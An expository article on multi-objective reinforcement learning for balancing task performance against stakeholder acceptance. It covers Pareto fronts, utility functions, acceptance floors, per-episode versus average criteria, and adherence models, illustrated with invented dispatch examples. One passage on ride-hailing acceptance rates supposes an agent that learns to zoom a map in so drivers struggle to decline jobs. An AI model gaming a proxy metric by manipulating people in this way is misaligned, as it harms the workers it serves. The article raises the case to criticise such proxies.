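# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for task performance and stakeholder acceptance: methods, choosing from the Pareto front, and limits

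## Performance and acceptance as two objectives for one learning agent

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once. The goals are often quantities that an engineer can measure. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator wants more energy, fewer irrigation deficits and less risk of flooding. Sometimes, though, one of the goals is a human reaction. A tool that tells drivers which job to take next should keep deliveries fast and be acceptable to the drivers. Task performance and acceptance by the people concerned are then separate objectives, and improving one can worsen the other.

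### From one reward to several

In ordinary reinforcement learning the learner, or agent, finds itself in some situation (a state), picks an action, and receives a number (a reward). The state then changes, partly by chance, and the agent chooses again. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, illustrates this with a traffic signal. The state is the number of cars waiting on each approach, the actions are the signal phases, and the reward is minus the total number of waiting cars. A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state, for instance "give green to the longer queue". The return adds up the rewards over time and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

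return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent learns by adjusting its policy to make the average return as high as it can. In Röpke's example, ten cars wait on the north–south road and four on the east–west road. A green phase clears its whole queue, one new car joins each queue before the next decision, and γ is 0.9. If the longer queue goes first, the number of waiting cars runs 14, 6, 3 and then stays at 3, for a return of −43.7. If the shorter queue goes first, the number runs 14, 12, 3 and then stays at 3, for a return of −49.1. Each return is a single number, so it is easy to see that starting with the longer queue is better.

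In the multi-objective case, the agent receives a reward vector, a list with one reward for each objective. Röpke adds a safety score to the traffic signal example and leaves the states, actions and probabilities unchanged. The return then becomes a list too. If one policy has shorter delays and another is safer, the two cannot be ranked without further information about priorities.

Two policies can still be ranked if one *Pareto dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes that some policy achieves and no other available outcome dominates.

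Suppose a dispatch tool can run any of five policies. Each policy has two scores out of 100, averaged over many working days, and higher scores are better. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Performance | Acceptance | Policies that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | none |
| B | 90 | 50 | none |
| C | 70 | 62 | none |
| D | 60 | 80 | none |
| E | 55 | 60 | C and D |

C and D both score higher than E on performance and acceptance, though C's lead on acceptance is only two points, so there is no reason to choose E if more of both is better. Each step from A to D loses performance and gains acceptance, so none of these four dominates another, and together they form the Pareto front. Moving from A to B loses 10 points of performance and gains 30 of acceptance, while moving from B to C loses 20 and gains 12. The front shows these trade-offs but not which of them are worth making.

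That information has to come from a *utility function*, which turns a vector of outcomes into one number expressing how much a person values it. The simplest is a weighted sum. Röpke compares two signal settings, one with ten minutes of delay per vehicle and a safety score of 9, the other with eight minutes and a score of 7. With weights of 0.3 on (negative) delay and 0.7 on safety, the safer setting scores higher, 3.3 to 2.5. With the weights swapped, the faster setting scores higher, −3.5 to −4.3. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that the function doesn't have to be written down and may stay implicit in the thinking of the person who chooses. As long as that person always prefers more of each objective to less, some policy on the front will be at least as good for them as any policy off it.

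A *selection rule* is any procedure that picks one policy from the Pareto front. It can be an explicit utility function, a vote, or a minimum level of acceptance.

### What "acceptance" can mean

Defining the performance objective is mostly engineering. Acceptance is harder to define because the word covers several things. Adell, Varhelyi and Nilsson (2014) complain that many studies of driver-support systems claim to have measured acceptance but few have defined it. A missing definition matters more for a learning agent than for a survey, because the agent will learn to increase whatever number the designer supplies.

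Acceptance has three meanings that need separating. The first is satisfaction with outcomes, or how content people are with what the system does to or for them. The second is willingness to follow advice, which later models express as adherence, the probability that a person does what the agent recommends. The third is endorsement by several groups with different interests, which depends on whether each group can support the policy, not only on whether the average person likes it.

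People can easily like a system without wanting to use it. Adell's 2007 workshop paper, *The concept of acceptance*, describes an accelerator pedal that helps drivers keep to the speed limit. Drivers rated the idea very positively, but their willingness to keep the device was rather low. This gap also affects performance, because the estimate Adell cites, that the pedal would cut injury accidents by 8 to 25 per cent, assumes that every car has one. Adell's 2009 thesis, *Driver Experience and Acceptance of Driver Support Systems*, defines acceptance as how far a person intends to use the system and make it part of their driving. Trials in Sweden, Hungary and Spain suggested that drivers might do so more to avoid the expense and embarrassment of speeding tickets than for safety. They also suggested that a month of use is too short to reveal drivers' lasting view, which is a problem for anyone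 who wants to train an agent on a quickly collected acceptance score.

The same split appears in research on office software. *A Theoretical Integration of User Satisfaction and Technology Acceptance* describes two literatures that developed in parallel and proposes a model to join them. The model separates beliefs about a system from beliefs about using it.

People can also follow advice without being happy about it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, interviewed 21 drivers for the ride-hailing services Uber and Lyft, whose apps tracked an "acceptance rate", the number of rides accepted divided by the number of requests sent. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request and could decline only by letting the time run out. One driver said the map was so zoomed in that it was hard to tell in time where the passenger was. A low rate could lead to a review or removal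 from the platform, and a high one could qualify the driver for guaranteed hourly pay. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how content drivers were. If a designer used it as the second reward and let the agent control the screen, the agent could learn to zoom the map in further, making it harder for drivers to judge which requests to decline.

The same interviews contain the reverse case. One driver went 17 miles to a pick-up, an unappealing assignment, because few drivers were out and the request made sense. Other drivers refused distant requests when they could see closer colleagues and the app offered no explanation. These are interviews about the apps as they were around 2014, so they cannot establish the size of any of these effects, but they do show that following and liking an assignment can diverge in both directions.

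Endorsement raises a different difficulty, because there may be no single acceptance score. *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (2022) cites a wildfire management simulation in which the best policy is to suppress every fire if the stakeholders are home owners, but to let every fire burn if they are naturalists.

In dispatch, too, stakeholders have different interests. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteer drivers move donated food. Its matching decisions determine which organisations receive food and how far volunteers drive, so they affect donors, volunteers, recipients and staff differently. Lee and colleagues also review earlier work in which people disagreed about what makes task allocation fair. Some groups wanted tasks assigned at random, some wanted everyone's preferences satisfied to a similar degree,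 and some wanted working time to count as well. As an example of failure, they cite software for setting school start times in Boston. Its developers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked values and constraints that mattered to the people affected, and the city did not adopt the software after the community pushed back.

An average can hide this kind of disagreement. Policy B's acceptance score of 50 could come from two equally large groups that both score it 50, or from one group at 95 and another at 5. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a utility function meant to represent everyone may well reflect average preferences and neglect minority views. One remedy they discuss is to give each group its own objective, then combine the scores with a function that puts the most weight on the worst-off. With weights of 0.7 for the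 lower score and 0.3 for the higher, the evenly split version of B still gets 50, while the polarised version drops to 32. The drawback is that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and most work considers two to four.

Here, *acceptance objective* means the reward that is supposed to capture acceptance, in any of these senses. Simulations usually don't include real people, so designers compute an *acceptance proxy* instead, such as passenger comfort or the number of times the system intervenes. The proxy doesn't establish whether people would accept the result.

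### Separate objectives or one tuned reward

The usual alternative is to combine all the objectives into a single reward. The designer assigns points and penalties to events, trains the agent, watches what it does, and changes the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable to the designer. Hayes and colleagues give five objections to this approach.

They call the procedure semi-blind because it tries only a few of the many possible weight combinations and stops at the first acceptable result, which may be far from the best available. Results also don't generally change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power output will not, in general, double the power. Their evidence comes from two studies on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions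 and found some policies that were better than those of the first. This is a fair illustration, but it is a single comparison on a machine and did not involve stakeholder acceptance.

Their next objection is that an engineer who sets the weights has to guess both what the decision makers prefer and how the agent will respond to the numbers. In the dispatch example, the firm and its drivers should decide whether gaining 30 points of acceptance justifies losing 10 points of performance, but an engineer who tunes a single reward makes that choice before either has seen the options. Roijers and colleagues add, from decision analysis, that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives, and that this is harder still for a committee whose members have different agendas. For acceptance, this seems the most persuasive of the objections, because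 the people who know what it is like to live with a policy rarely write the reward.

Separate objectives also make a decision easier to explain afterwards. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. If the agent uses one combined value, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. An agent that keeps the values separate can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. A person can then argue about whether the estimate or the priorities were wrong.

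The two remaining objections concern the preferences themselves. First, some preferences are not weighted sums, and for those a reward fixed in advance can break the step-by-step addition of rewards that standard algorithms rely on. Second, preferences change, and a system with a single policy must then learn again, while one that has stored several policies can switch between them.

The last argument is limited to changes in preferences, which the guide distinguishes from changes in the environment. The two are easy to confuse when acceptance is an objective. If managers come to care more about drivers, they can move from B to D without any new training. If drivers come to resent long pick-ups they used to tolerate, the acceptance scores in the table are out of date, and choosing again from the same table may not help.

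A serious argument for using a single objective is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that anything we mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Roijers and colleagues observe that the hypothesis allows for problems with several objectives but implies that they can always be converted into problems with one. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to their paper, hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective methods as solutions to specialised cases and prefer a general solution. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats multi-objective problems as one of the standard challenges to the hypothesis and cites proofs that some of them cannot be converted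 into single-objective problems.

A designer needs to ask whether the weights are known and whether they will change. If the utility function is known in advance and fixed, Vamplew and colleagues agree that the agent can learn one policy that is optimal for it. A single reward is enough for a trading program whose only purpose is profit, or for a system whose objectives are goods with stable market prices. Learning a set of policies in these cases would take more computation, and the extra policies would go unused. A set is more useful when prices change. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport network that must buy pollution credits at a price that varies from day to day. If replanning each day is infeasible, it makes sense to compute a set of policies once and look up the right one when the price is known.

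A dispatch firm could add up the penalties for late deliveries and the compensation for unwanted jobs, and train one policy on the total, if a contract fixed those amounts and they covered everything the parties cared about. An accountant can estimate the cost of complaints and resignations. It is much less clear what sum would represent the endorsement of a group that thinks the policy is unfair, and a designer who chooses one anyway has settled the dispute on that group's behalf.

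## What can be proved about combining the two objectives

The theory of weighted sums is nearly complete. Results are harder to prove for the rules people tend to propose when acceptance matters, such as a minimum acceptance level. The five invented dispatch policies illustrate most of the results. Their (performance, acceptance) scores were A (100, 20), B (90, 50), C (70, 62), D (60, 80) and E (55, 60), which is dominated.

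### Weighted sums

If w is the weight on performance, a number between 0 and 1, then

score = w × performance + (1 − w) × acceptance

| Weight on performance | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84 | 82 | 68.4 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 68 | 74 | 66.8 | 68 |
| 0.4 | 52 | 66 | 65.2 | 72 |

A and B tie at a weight w of 0.75, and B and D tie at 0.5. So A wins when w is above 0.75, B wins between 0.5 and 0.75, and D wins below 0.5. C never wins, because it beats B only when w is below 0.375 and beats D only when w is above about 0.64.

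The reason is visible on a plot with performance on the horizontal axis and acceptance on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. The winner is the last policy this line touches as it slides up and to the right. The line from B to D passes through (70, 70), eight points of acceptance above C, so the sliding line, whatever its slope, passes C before it reaches the last of the other policies.

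A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible weighted sum. Here it consists of A, B and D. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who prefers a site with a mix of two minerals because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If that site is poorer overall, it can lie in a dent too. Compromises between stakeholders may often lie in dents, which is a reason to be wary of weighted sums when one objective is acceptance.

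The weights also depend on the units. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even with a small weight. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of states, actions and rewards.) With acceptance recorded out of 100, equal weights leave B and D tied at 70 and A behind at 60. If the firm recorded acceptance out of 10 instead, equal weights would give A 51, B 47.5 and D 34, so A would win.

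### Acceptance floors and random mixing

An *acceptance floor* is the minimum acceptance a policy must reach to be compared on performance. A floor of 60 eliminates A and B. C performs best among the remaining policies, so this rule selects C, which no weighted sum can select.

A floor is a severe rule, though, because any policy that meets such a constraint, as Roijers and colleagues define it, outranks any policy that fails it. E therefore outranks B, although its performance is 35 points lower and its acceptance only 10 points higher. Small changes in the floor can also have large effects. With a floor of 50, the firm could run B and gain 20 points of performance over C, but with a floor of 63 it would have to run D and lose 10 points relative to C.

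A less drastic way to reach C is to use the *Tchebycheff function*, which measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. The policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest wins, and a tiny extra term breaks ties. If the ideal is 100 for performance and 80 for acceptance, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the largest weighted shortfall is 36 for A, 18 for B, 12 for C and 16 for D, so C wins. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof that every policy on the Pareto front wins under some choice of these weights.

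All this assumes that the firm runs one policy all the time. If the firm instead picks D with probability one third each morning and B otherwise, performance averages 80 and acceptance 60. This mixture meets the floor on average and has 10 points more performance than C. An even mixture of B and D averages 75 on performance and 65 on acceptance, which is better than C on both objectives, so C is no longer on the Pareto front once the firm allows mixing.

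Roijers and colleagues prove the general result that mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set can reach every Pareto-optimal average return. A designer who accepts mixing and cares only about averages can therefore ignore dents in the front. Li and colleagues show that the average returns of all policies that depend only on the current state, including those that choose actions at random, form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that involves no chance. With two objectives, the front is a chain of straight segments between neighbouring corners. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and some chance of starting in every state.

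The amount of randomness can be small. Roijers and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Feinberg and Shwartz for problems with one objective to maximise and minimum levels on M others. If any policy meets all the minimums, an optimal policy needs at most M random actions and can be deterministic after some point. With a minimum level on acceptance alone, it needs at most one random action.

A fixed schedule can sometimes replace the coin flip. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White (1982), an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two gives a higher total on both objectives than always taking the third whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.5. At 0.9, the discounted totals are about 15.8 and 14.2, compared with 10 and 10 for the third action. A dispatch firm could similarly run B for two days and D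 on the third, and publish the schedule. Roijers and colleagues remark that flipping a coin may be inappropriate for choosing a patient's treatment, and drivers might feel the same about their shifts. A fixed schedule would meet that objection, but drivers could still object to the B days.

### Judging the average or judging each episode

Suppose for simplicity that each day's score equals the average for the policy used that day. Under the mixture, two days in three then have an acceptance score of 50, ten points below the floor. The monthly figure is still 60, which satisfies a manager who looks at it, but a driver who judges each shift separately sees the floor broken most of the time and may well reject the system.

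Researchers distinguish the two views by the order of two operations. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) averages the outcomes over many episodes and then applies the utility function. *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) applies the utility function to each episode and then averages:

SER = utility(average outcome)

ESR = average(utility of each outcome)

Let utility equal performance when acceptance is at least 60, and zero otherwise. Under SER, the mixture has a utility of 80 and C has 70. Under ESR, the ranking reverses: the mixture has a utility of zero on two days and 60 on the third, an average of 20, while C still has 70. This cannot happen with a weighted sum, because the result is the same whether the weights are applied before or after averaging.

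In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) regard SER as sensible for recurring decisions, but note that it does not optimise the result of any particular episode. A policy can be optimal under SER yet have zero value under ESR if it does well on only one of the two objectives in each episode. The right criterion depends on how people judge, so we cannot determine it by proof.

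The designer also has to decide what counts as an episode. If the firm tosses its coin once for each driver instead of each morning, the averages over the workforce are the same, but two thirds of the drivers remain at 50 permanently.

Knowing each policy's average on each objective is not enough to choose between policies under ESR. In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues describe a patient who wants a balance between effective treatment and comfort, with utility equal to the product of the two. The first plan gives full effectiveness and no comfort half the time, and the reverse otherwise, so each averages 0.5. The second plan always gives 0.45 of each. The first Pareto dominates the second on averages, so a standard algorithm would discard the second. But the first plan always has a utility of 0 and the second always has 0.2025, so a patient who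 goes through treatment once should prefer the second.

C's 62 might also come from half the days at 74 and half at 50, and then C too would break a daily floor half the time. Röpke and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of outcomes. They keep a larger set of policies that includes the Pareto front, so decision makers must choose from a longer list. For two objectives, they prove that this set contains the best policies under ESR for decision makers who are risk-averse in a specified sense.

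### When randomising enlarges the front

The gain from mixing depends on the problem. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) studies this gain for one-off yes-or-no decisions such as loans, not for sequences of actions. Its performance objective is the decision maker's expected benefit, such as a lender's profit. Its second objective compares the expected benefit to different groups of applicants, using costs and benefits that the researchers set. This computed fairness score is at best a proxy for acceptance. One version aims to shrink the gap between groups, and the other aims to raise the expected benefit of the worst-off group.

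Their main proposition is that stochastic policies strictly enlarge the attainable front if and only if the front of deterministic policies lacks the curvature that the fairness measure implies. Roughly, this means the deterministic front has a dent like the one around C. Two corollaries express this condition in terms of payoffs. If the aim is to shrink the gap, randomising helps when the lender gains far more from a good loan than it loses on a bad one. If the aim is to help the worst-off, the lender's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

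The claim that randomising between policies helps if the front has a dent is convincing, because mixtures fill dents. The claim that it helps only in that case looks too strong. Suppose one policy favours the first group by 5 points and another favours the second group by 5. Each has a gap of 5, but choosing between them by coin toss gives both groups the same expected benefit, so the gap is 0. That is better than any point on the line between the two policies, whether or not the front has a dent. The proof shows that mixtures do at least as well as that line, but then assumes they can do no better. A deterministic front without dents is therefore not enough reason to rule out randomising.

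In the experiments, the gain from randomising varied with the aim and the dataset. Gupta and colleagues compare fronts by normalised hypervolume, which is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies dominates, as a fraction of the largest possible. With the same rule for every group and the aim of shrinking the gap, randomising raised the hypervolume from 0.01 to 0.30 on the Home Credit test data, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 on the German Credit test data. When the aim was to help the worst-off, the hypervolume on the Home Credit test data stayed at 0.85.

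Both fairness measures use each group's average benefit, so they follow SER. Each applicant gets only one decision, however, and may not be satisfied by a fair average. Gupta and colleagues say that randomising requires clear communication, auditing and a justification, and they don't recommend it everywhere.

### Why a floor needs a running total

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. An agent that uses it can plan from its current state and ignore how it got there. A weighted sum of the objectives works with this equation because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them over time gives the same result as totaling each objective's rewards first and then weighting the totals.

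A nonlinear utility does not split up in this way, so the best action in a given state can depend on the rewards already collected. In an example from Peng and colleagues, utility is the product of two objectives and an agent chooses between a future worth (1, 1) and one worth (10, 0). If only future rewards count, the first is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second is better, with a product of 100 against 11.

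A floor has the same effect. Suppose a driver has one job left, and the dispatcher can assign either a fast job that adds nothing to acceptance or a slower one that adds five points. If the day's acceptance is already 60, the fast job is better. If it is 55, only the slower job will raise it to the floor.

The repair is to treat the rewards so far as part of the state. Researchers call the combination an *augmented state*. In the version that Peng and colleagues derive, s is the ordinary state, R the reward vector accumulated so far, t the number of steps left, T the length of the episode, and u the utility function:

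V(s, R, 0) = u(R)

V(s, R, t) = the maximum over actions a of the average, over next states s′, of V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1)

Each step adds the new reward to the running total and passes the total on. The recursion applies the utility function only once, to the complete total, when no steps remain. It works again because the state contains everything relevant.

The drawback is that the number of possible totals can be very large. Peng and colleagues therefore round each total down to a grid, and prove that on a fine enough grid their algorithm comes within any chosen margin of the best possible ESR. For a fixed number of objectives, computing time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions and the length of the episode. It grows exponentially with the number of objectives, which is tolerable when there are two. The first theorem applies when the environment's dynamics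 are known, and a second extends the guarantee, with high probability, to an agent that has to learn them.

Two of the conditions matter for acceptance. The first is that the same action in the same state always brings the same reward. Learning the average of a noisy reward is enough for a weighted sum but not for a nonlinear utility. Drivers who react differently to the same job on different days violate this condition, unless the state includes whatever explains the difference.

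The second condition is that utility changes smoothly. A hard floor doesn't meet it, because rounding acceptance from 60 down to 59.9 can eliminate all utility. A designer could replace the floor with a steep ramp, so that utility falls quickly but not instantly below 60. But for two objectives, halving the ramp's width roughly quadruples the bound on computing time.

Peng and colleagues tested something like a ramp in a small simulated world where an agent gathers resources and avoids enemies. Damage carried no penalty up to a set limit and an increasingly steep one beyond it. Their algorithm scored 3.4, and the best of the alternatives scored 1.4. In a simulated taxi task with two queues of passengers, where the score was the number of rides for the worse-served queue, their algorithm scored 3.0, and a method that switches between two single-objective policies scored 4.1. The guarantee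 doesn't cover these runs, which used a coarser grid than the theorem requires. Neither simulation measured acceptance by people.

### Rewards after deployment

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that has stopped learning no longer needs rewards, because it can follow its policy by observing the state. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent whose state includes a running total of rewards must keep receiving them, or it can't tell which augmented state it is in.

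They illustrate this with a two-step problem in which utility is the smaller of the two objectives' total rewards. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. At the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. If its choice can depend on the first reward, it picks the other one and always ends with (4, 4), a utility of 4. If not, it repeats the first reward half the time, which gives a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

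One possible fix is to train a model to predict rewards and use its predictions in place of the real ones. In this case, the model predicts the average first reward, (2, 2), which never occurs, and the old policy still averages 2. Vamplew and Foale then add a safe route that always ends with (3, 3). An agent trained on predicted rewards from the start would take this route and get 3. They therefore advise training the agent on the reward model from the start if the real rewards will be missing after deployment. The problem is milder under SER, because earlier work already proposed keeping a running total of expected rewards, and a model can supply those.

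The requirement is hardest to meet when acceptance is measured by surveys, which their note doesn't discuss. A dispatch firm's app records every delivery time, but the firm learns about acceptance only when drivers answer questions. It might question them after every job during a trial, but it is unlikely to keep this up for years, and having to rate every job would soon make drivers dislike the system more. If the live system has only one survey a quarter, an agent whose policy depends on that day's acceptance so far has no value to use.

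The solution depends on the period the floor covers. If the firm only wants average acceptance to stay above 60, it can run C, or the published rota of B and D, without keeping a running total. It then needs surveys only to check that the scores in its table are still accurate.

If the floor applies to each shift, asking the driver one question at the end of the shift may be enough. Vamplew and Foale exempt problems in which all rewards arrive at the end of an episode, because the running total is then the same in every earlier state. The same reasoning applies when only the acceptance reward arrives at the end, as long as the app supplies the running performance total. But the driver's answer presumably depends on the jobs done during the shift, so the state has to include a record of them, such as the number of long pick-ups, which the app can log without asking anyone.

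A floor on each month's acceptance, with weekly surveys, is harder because the agent needs the month's total so far, which the firm has to collect or predict. A prediction based on logged jobs is the same for every driver with the same log. The agent then cannot make up for one driver's bad week if the cause wasn't logged, even if that driver would gladly have reported it.

### Stakeholders with different beliefs

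Firms and drivers can want different things and also disagree about how the world works, which the discussion so far has left out. For example, a manager may expect drivers to get used to long pick-ups, while the drivers expect many resignations. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that such disagreements change how a machine should weigh the interests of the people it serves.

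In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement in advance.

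A robot that looks first and then applies fixed weights cannot carry out this arrangement. With equal weights, splitting the cake is worth 20 and giving it all to either person is worth 15, so the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Critch proves that every other choice of fixed weights also leaves at least one of the two people expecting less than 27.

He derives a recursion that any Pareto-optimal policy must satisfy. At each step, the machine multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability, under that party's beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far given its actions. For each possible action, it multiplies the result by the utility the party would now expect, on its own beliefs, if the machine took that action and followed the same rule afterward. It adds these products across the parties and chooses the action with the largest sum. Each party's influence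 therefore grows or shrinks over time depending on how well its beliefs fit the observations.

With equal starting weights of 0.5, seeing red changes Alice's weight to 0.45 and Bob's to 0.05. Giving Alice the cake is then worth 13.5, compared with 10 for splitting it and 1.5 for giving it to Bob, so Alice gets the cake, as they agreed.

A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some fixed weighted sum of the value each party expects at the outset, given its own beliefs. Applying the same weights again after observations have changed those expectations is a mistake, unless the parties share the same beliefs. In that case, their weights all change by the same factor, so the fixed weights remain correct throughout.

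In the dispatch case, the firm and its drivers could agree to give performance more weight if complaints stay low for three months, and acceptance more weight if complaints rise. Both might sign because each expects to win, but they can't both be right. In the cake example, once the robot has looked at the cake, one owner has 30 and the other has nothing, when they could have had 20 each. Such an agreement is Pareto optimal by the expectations people had when they signed, but drivers can withdraw their acceptance on any later day. Those who predicted wrongly lose influence just when events have gone against them. This seems a doubtful model of endorsement by several groups, unless the losing side still considers itself bound by the agreement.

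Critch also acknowledges that he assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them. He notes that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since a machine that ignores Bob completely can satisfy it, and that parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement.

### Correct rewards and exact values

All these proofs assume the reward function is correct. Peng and colleagues guarantee a result close to the best possible under the rewards they were given. Critch assumes that the machine knows each party's utility function, and lists learning those functions as an open problem. If C's score of 62 measured how quickly drivers tap a button instead of their acceptance, every theorem above would still hold, but the firm would be guaranteed a minimum tapping speed, not a minimum level of acceptance.

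The results on fronts, floors and mixtures also compare exact averages, whereas a firm has only estimates from a limited number of training episodes or survey answers. How much this matters depends on the rule for choosing a policy. With a weight of 0.6 on performance, B leads by six points, so an error of three points in one policy's acceptance score would not change the choice. The same error could mean that C's true acceptance is 59, and a firm with a floor of 60 would break its own rule unknowingly. The mixture of B and D is more exposed because its estimated acceptance is exactly 60, so if that estimate is at all too high, the true value is below the floor.

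## Models in which people may reject the advice

When an agent only gives advice, a designer can treat acceptance as a probability that affects what happens next, instead of as a second reward. A driver who rejects a suggested job takes a different one, which changes the deliveries, and any resulting loss lowers measured performance. The agent can then learn from a single reward, provided it can predict how people respond to its advice.

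### Advice mixed with habit

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, start with a person who has a usual way of working, the baseline policy, and an algorithm that recommends something else. If the person follows the recommendation with probability θ (their adherence), the policy they actually carry out is a mixture:

executed policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

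The designer must find the recommendation that yields the most reward when people follow some of the advice and reject the rest. This may differ from the policy that would yield the most reward if everyone obeyed.

Suppose a worker's routine action pays 5 and ends the task. A preparatory step pays 10 if the worker also follows a second recommendation, and 0 otherwise. A worker who always obeys should take the preparatory step. A worker with adherence θ follows both recommendations with probability θ² and falls back on the routine action at the start with probability 1 − θ, so recommending the preparatory step is worth

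10θ² + 5(1 − θ)

| Adherence θ | Recommend preparatory step | Recommend routine action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

The preparatory step is the better advice only when θ exceeds 0.5. At θ = 0.4, the firm does worse than it would with no algorithm, because in 24 per cent of tasks the worker follows the first recommendation and rejects the second. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice designed for perfect adherence does arbitrarily worse than the baseline.

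Adjusting the advice to θ removes this danger. The best achievable return is never below the baseline and never falls as θ rises. The best recommendation changes only at a finite number of values of θ (here, at 0.5), so a rough estimate of adherence is often enough. The designer can find this recommendation with standard planning methods by building the person's habit into the rewards and transition probabilities. If the designer knows only a range for θ, the safest plan is to assume the lowest value. For a range of 0.4 to 0.8, this means recommending the routine action, which guarantees a return of 5 but falls 2.4 short of the best achievable return if θ is 0.8.

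The basic model uses the same θ in every state, though Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that it can vary by state. In the example, if θ₁ and θ₂ are the adherence levels for the two recommendations, the preparatory advice has value 10θ₁θ₂ + 5(1 − θ₁). For any positive θ₁, this exceeds 5 only if θ₂ is above 0.5. A campaign that raised θ₁ from 0.4 to 0.9 but left θ₂ at 0.4 would reduce the value from 4.6 to 4.1.

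The value of advice also depends on who refuses it, but the formula assumes that each decision to follow is an independent draw. If 40 per cent of workers always follow and the rest never do, average adherence is still 0.4, but the preparatory advice is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet list random adherence that persists over time as unresolved, so a firm would need to check whether the same people keep refusing before applying their results to a workforce average.

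Their simulations measure how much return is lost by ignoring partial adherence, as a share of the best return possible at each θ. In a machine-maintenance problem with ten states, the loss reaches 13.34 per cent when the operator habitually waits instead of repairing, but falls to zero once θ reaches 0.88. If the operator's habit is to repair a broken machine, the largest loss is 4.01 per cent. In a stylised medical problem with three doses, the largest loss is 6.52 per cent when the habit is always to choose the low dose, 0.97 per cent for the medium dose and close to zero for the high dose. The loss therefore depends heavily on what people do when they refuse, as well as on how often they refuse. These figures are for the worst values of θ in small invented problems, and I would not expect 13 per cent to be typical.

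The designer can ignore adherence when choosing the advice if actions affect only the immediate reward and not the next situation, as when unrelated patients arrive one after another. Refusals then lower the return but don't change which advice is best.

### Learning adherence from refusals

A new system won't know θ in advance. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate it during learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards, Q, for each action in each state, and after every step moves one entry towards a target. The usual target assumes that the best action will come next. Theirs allows for refusal:

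target = reward + γ × [θ̂ × best Q in the next state + (1 − θ̂) × Q of the habitual action there]

Here θ̂ is the fraction of recommendations followed so far. If the person has followed seven out of ten, following the next one raises θ̂ from 0.70 to 0.73. In the worked example, without discounting, the entry for the preparatory step approaches 10θ̂ and the entry for the routine action approaches 5, so the algorithm correctly switches between them at θ̂ = 0.5.

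Faros and colleagues give a proof that the table converges to the optimal values if θ is fixed, the habit is known and deterministic, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. One step of the proof assumes that, given the past, the running estimate equals the true θ on average, which is true only in the limit. This error looks repairable. Their simulations use a learning rate of 0.9, which violates the theorem's condition on the learning rate if it is held constant.

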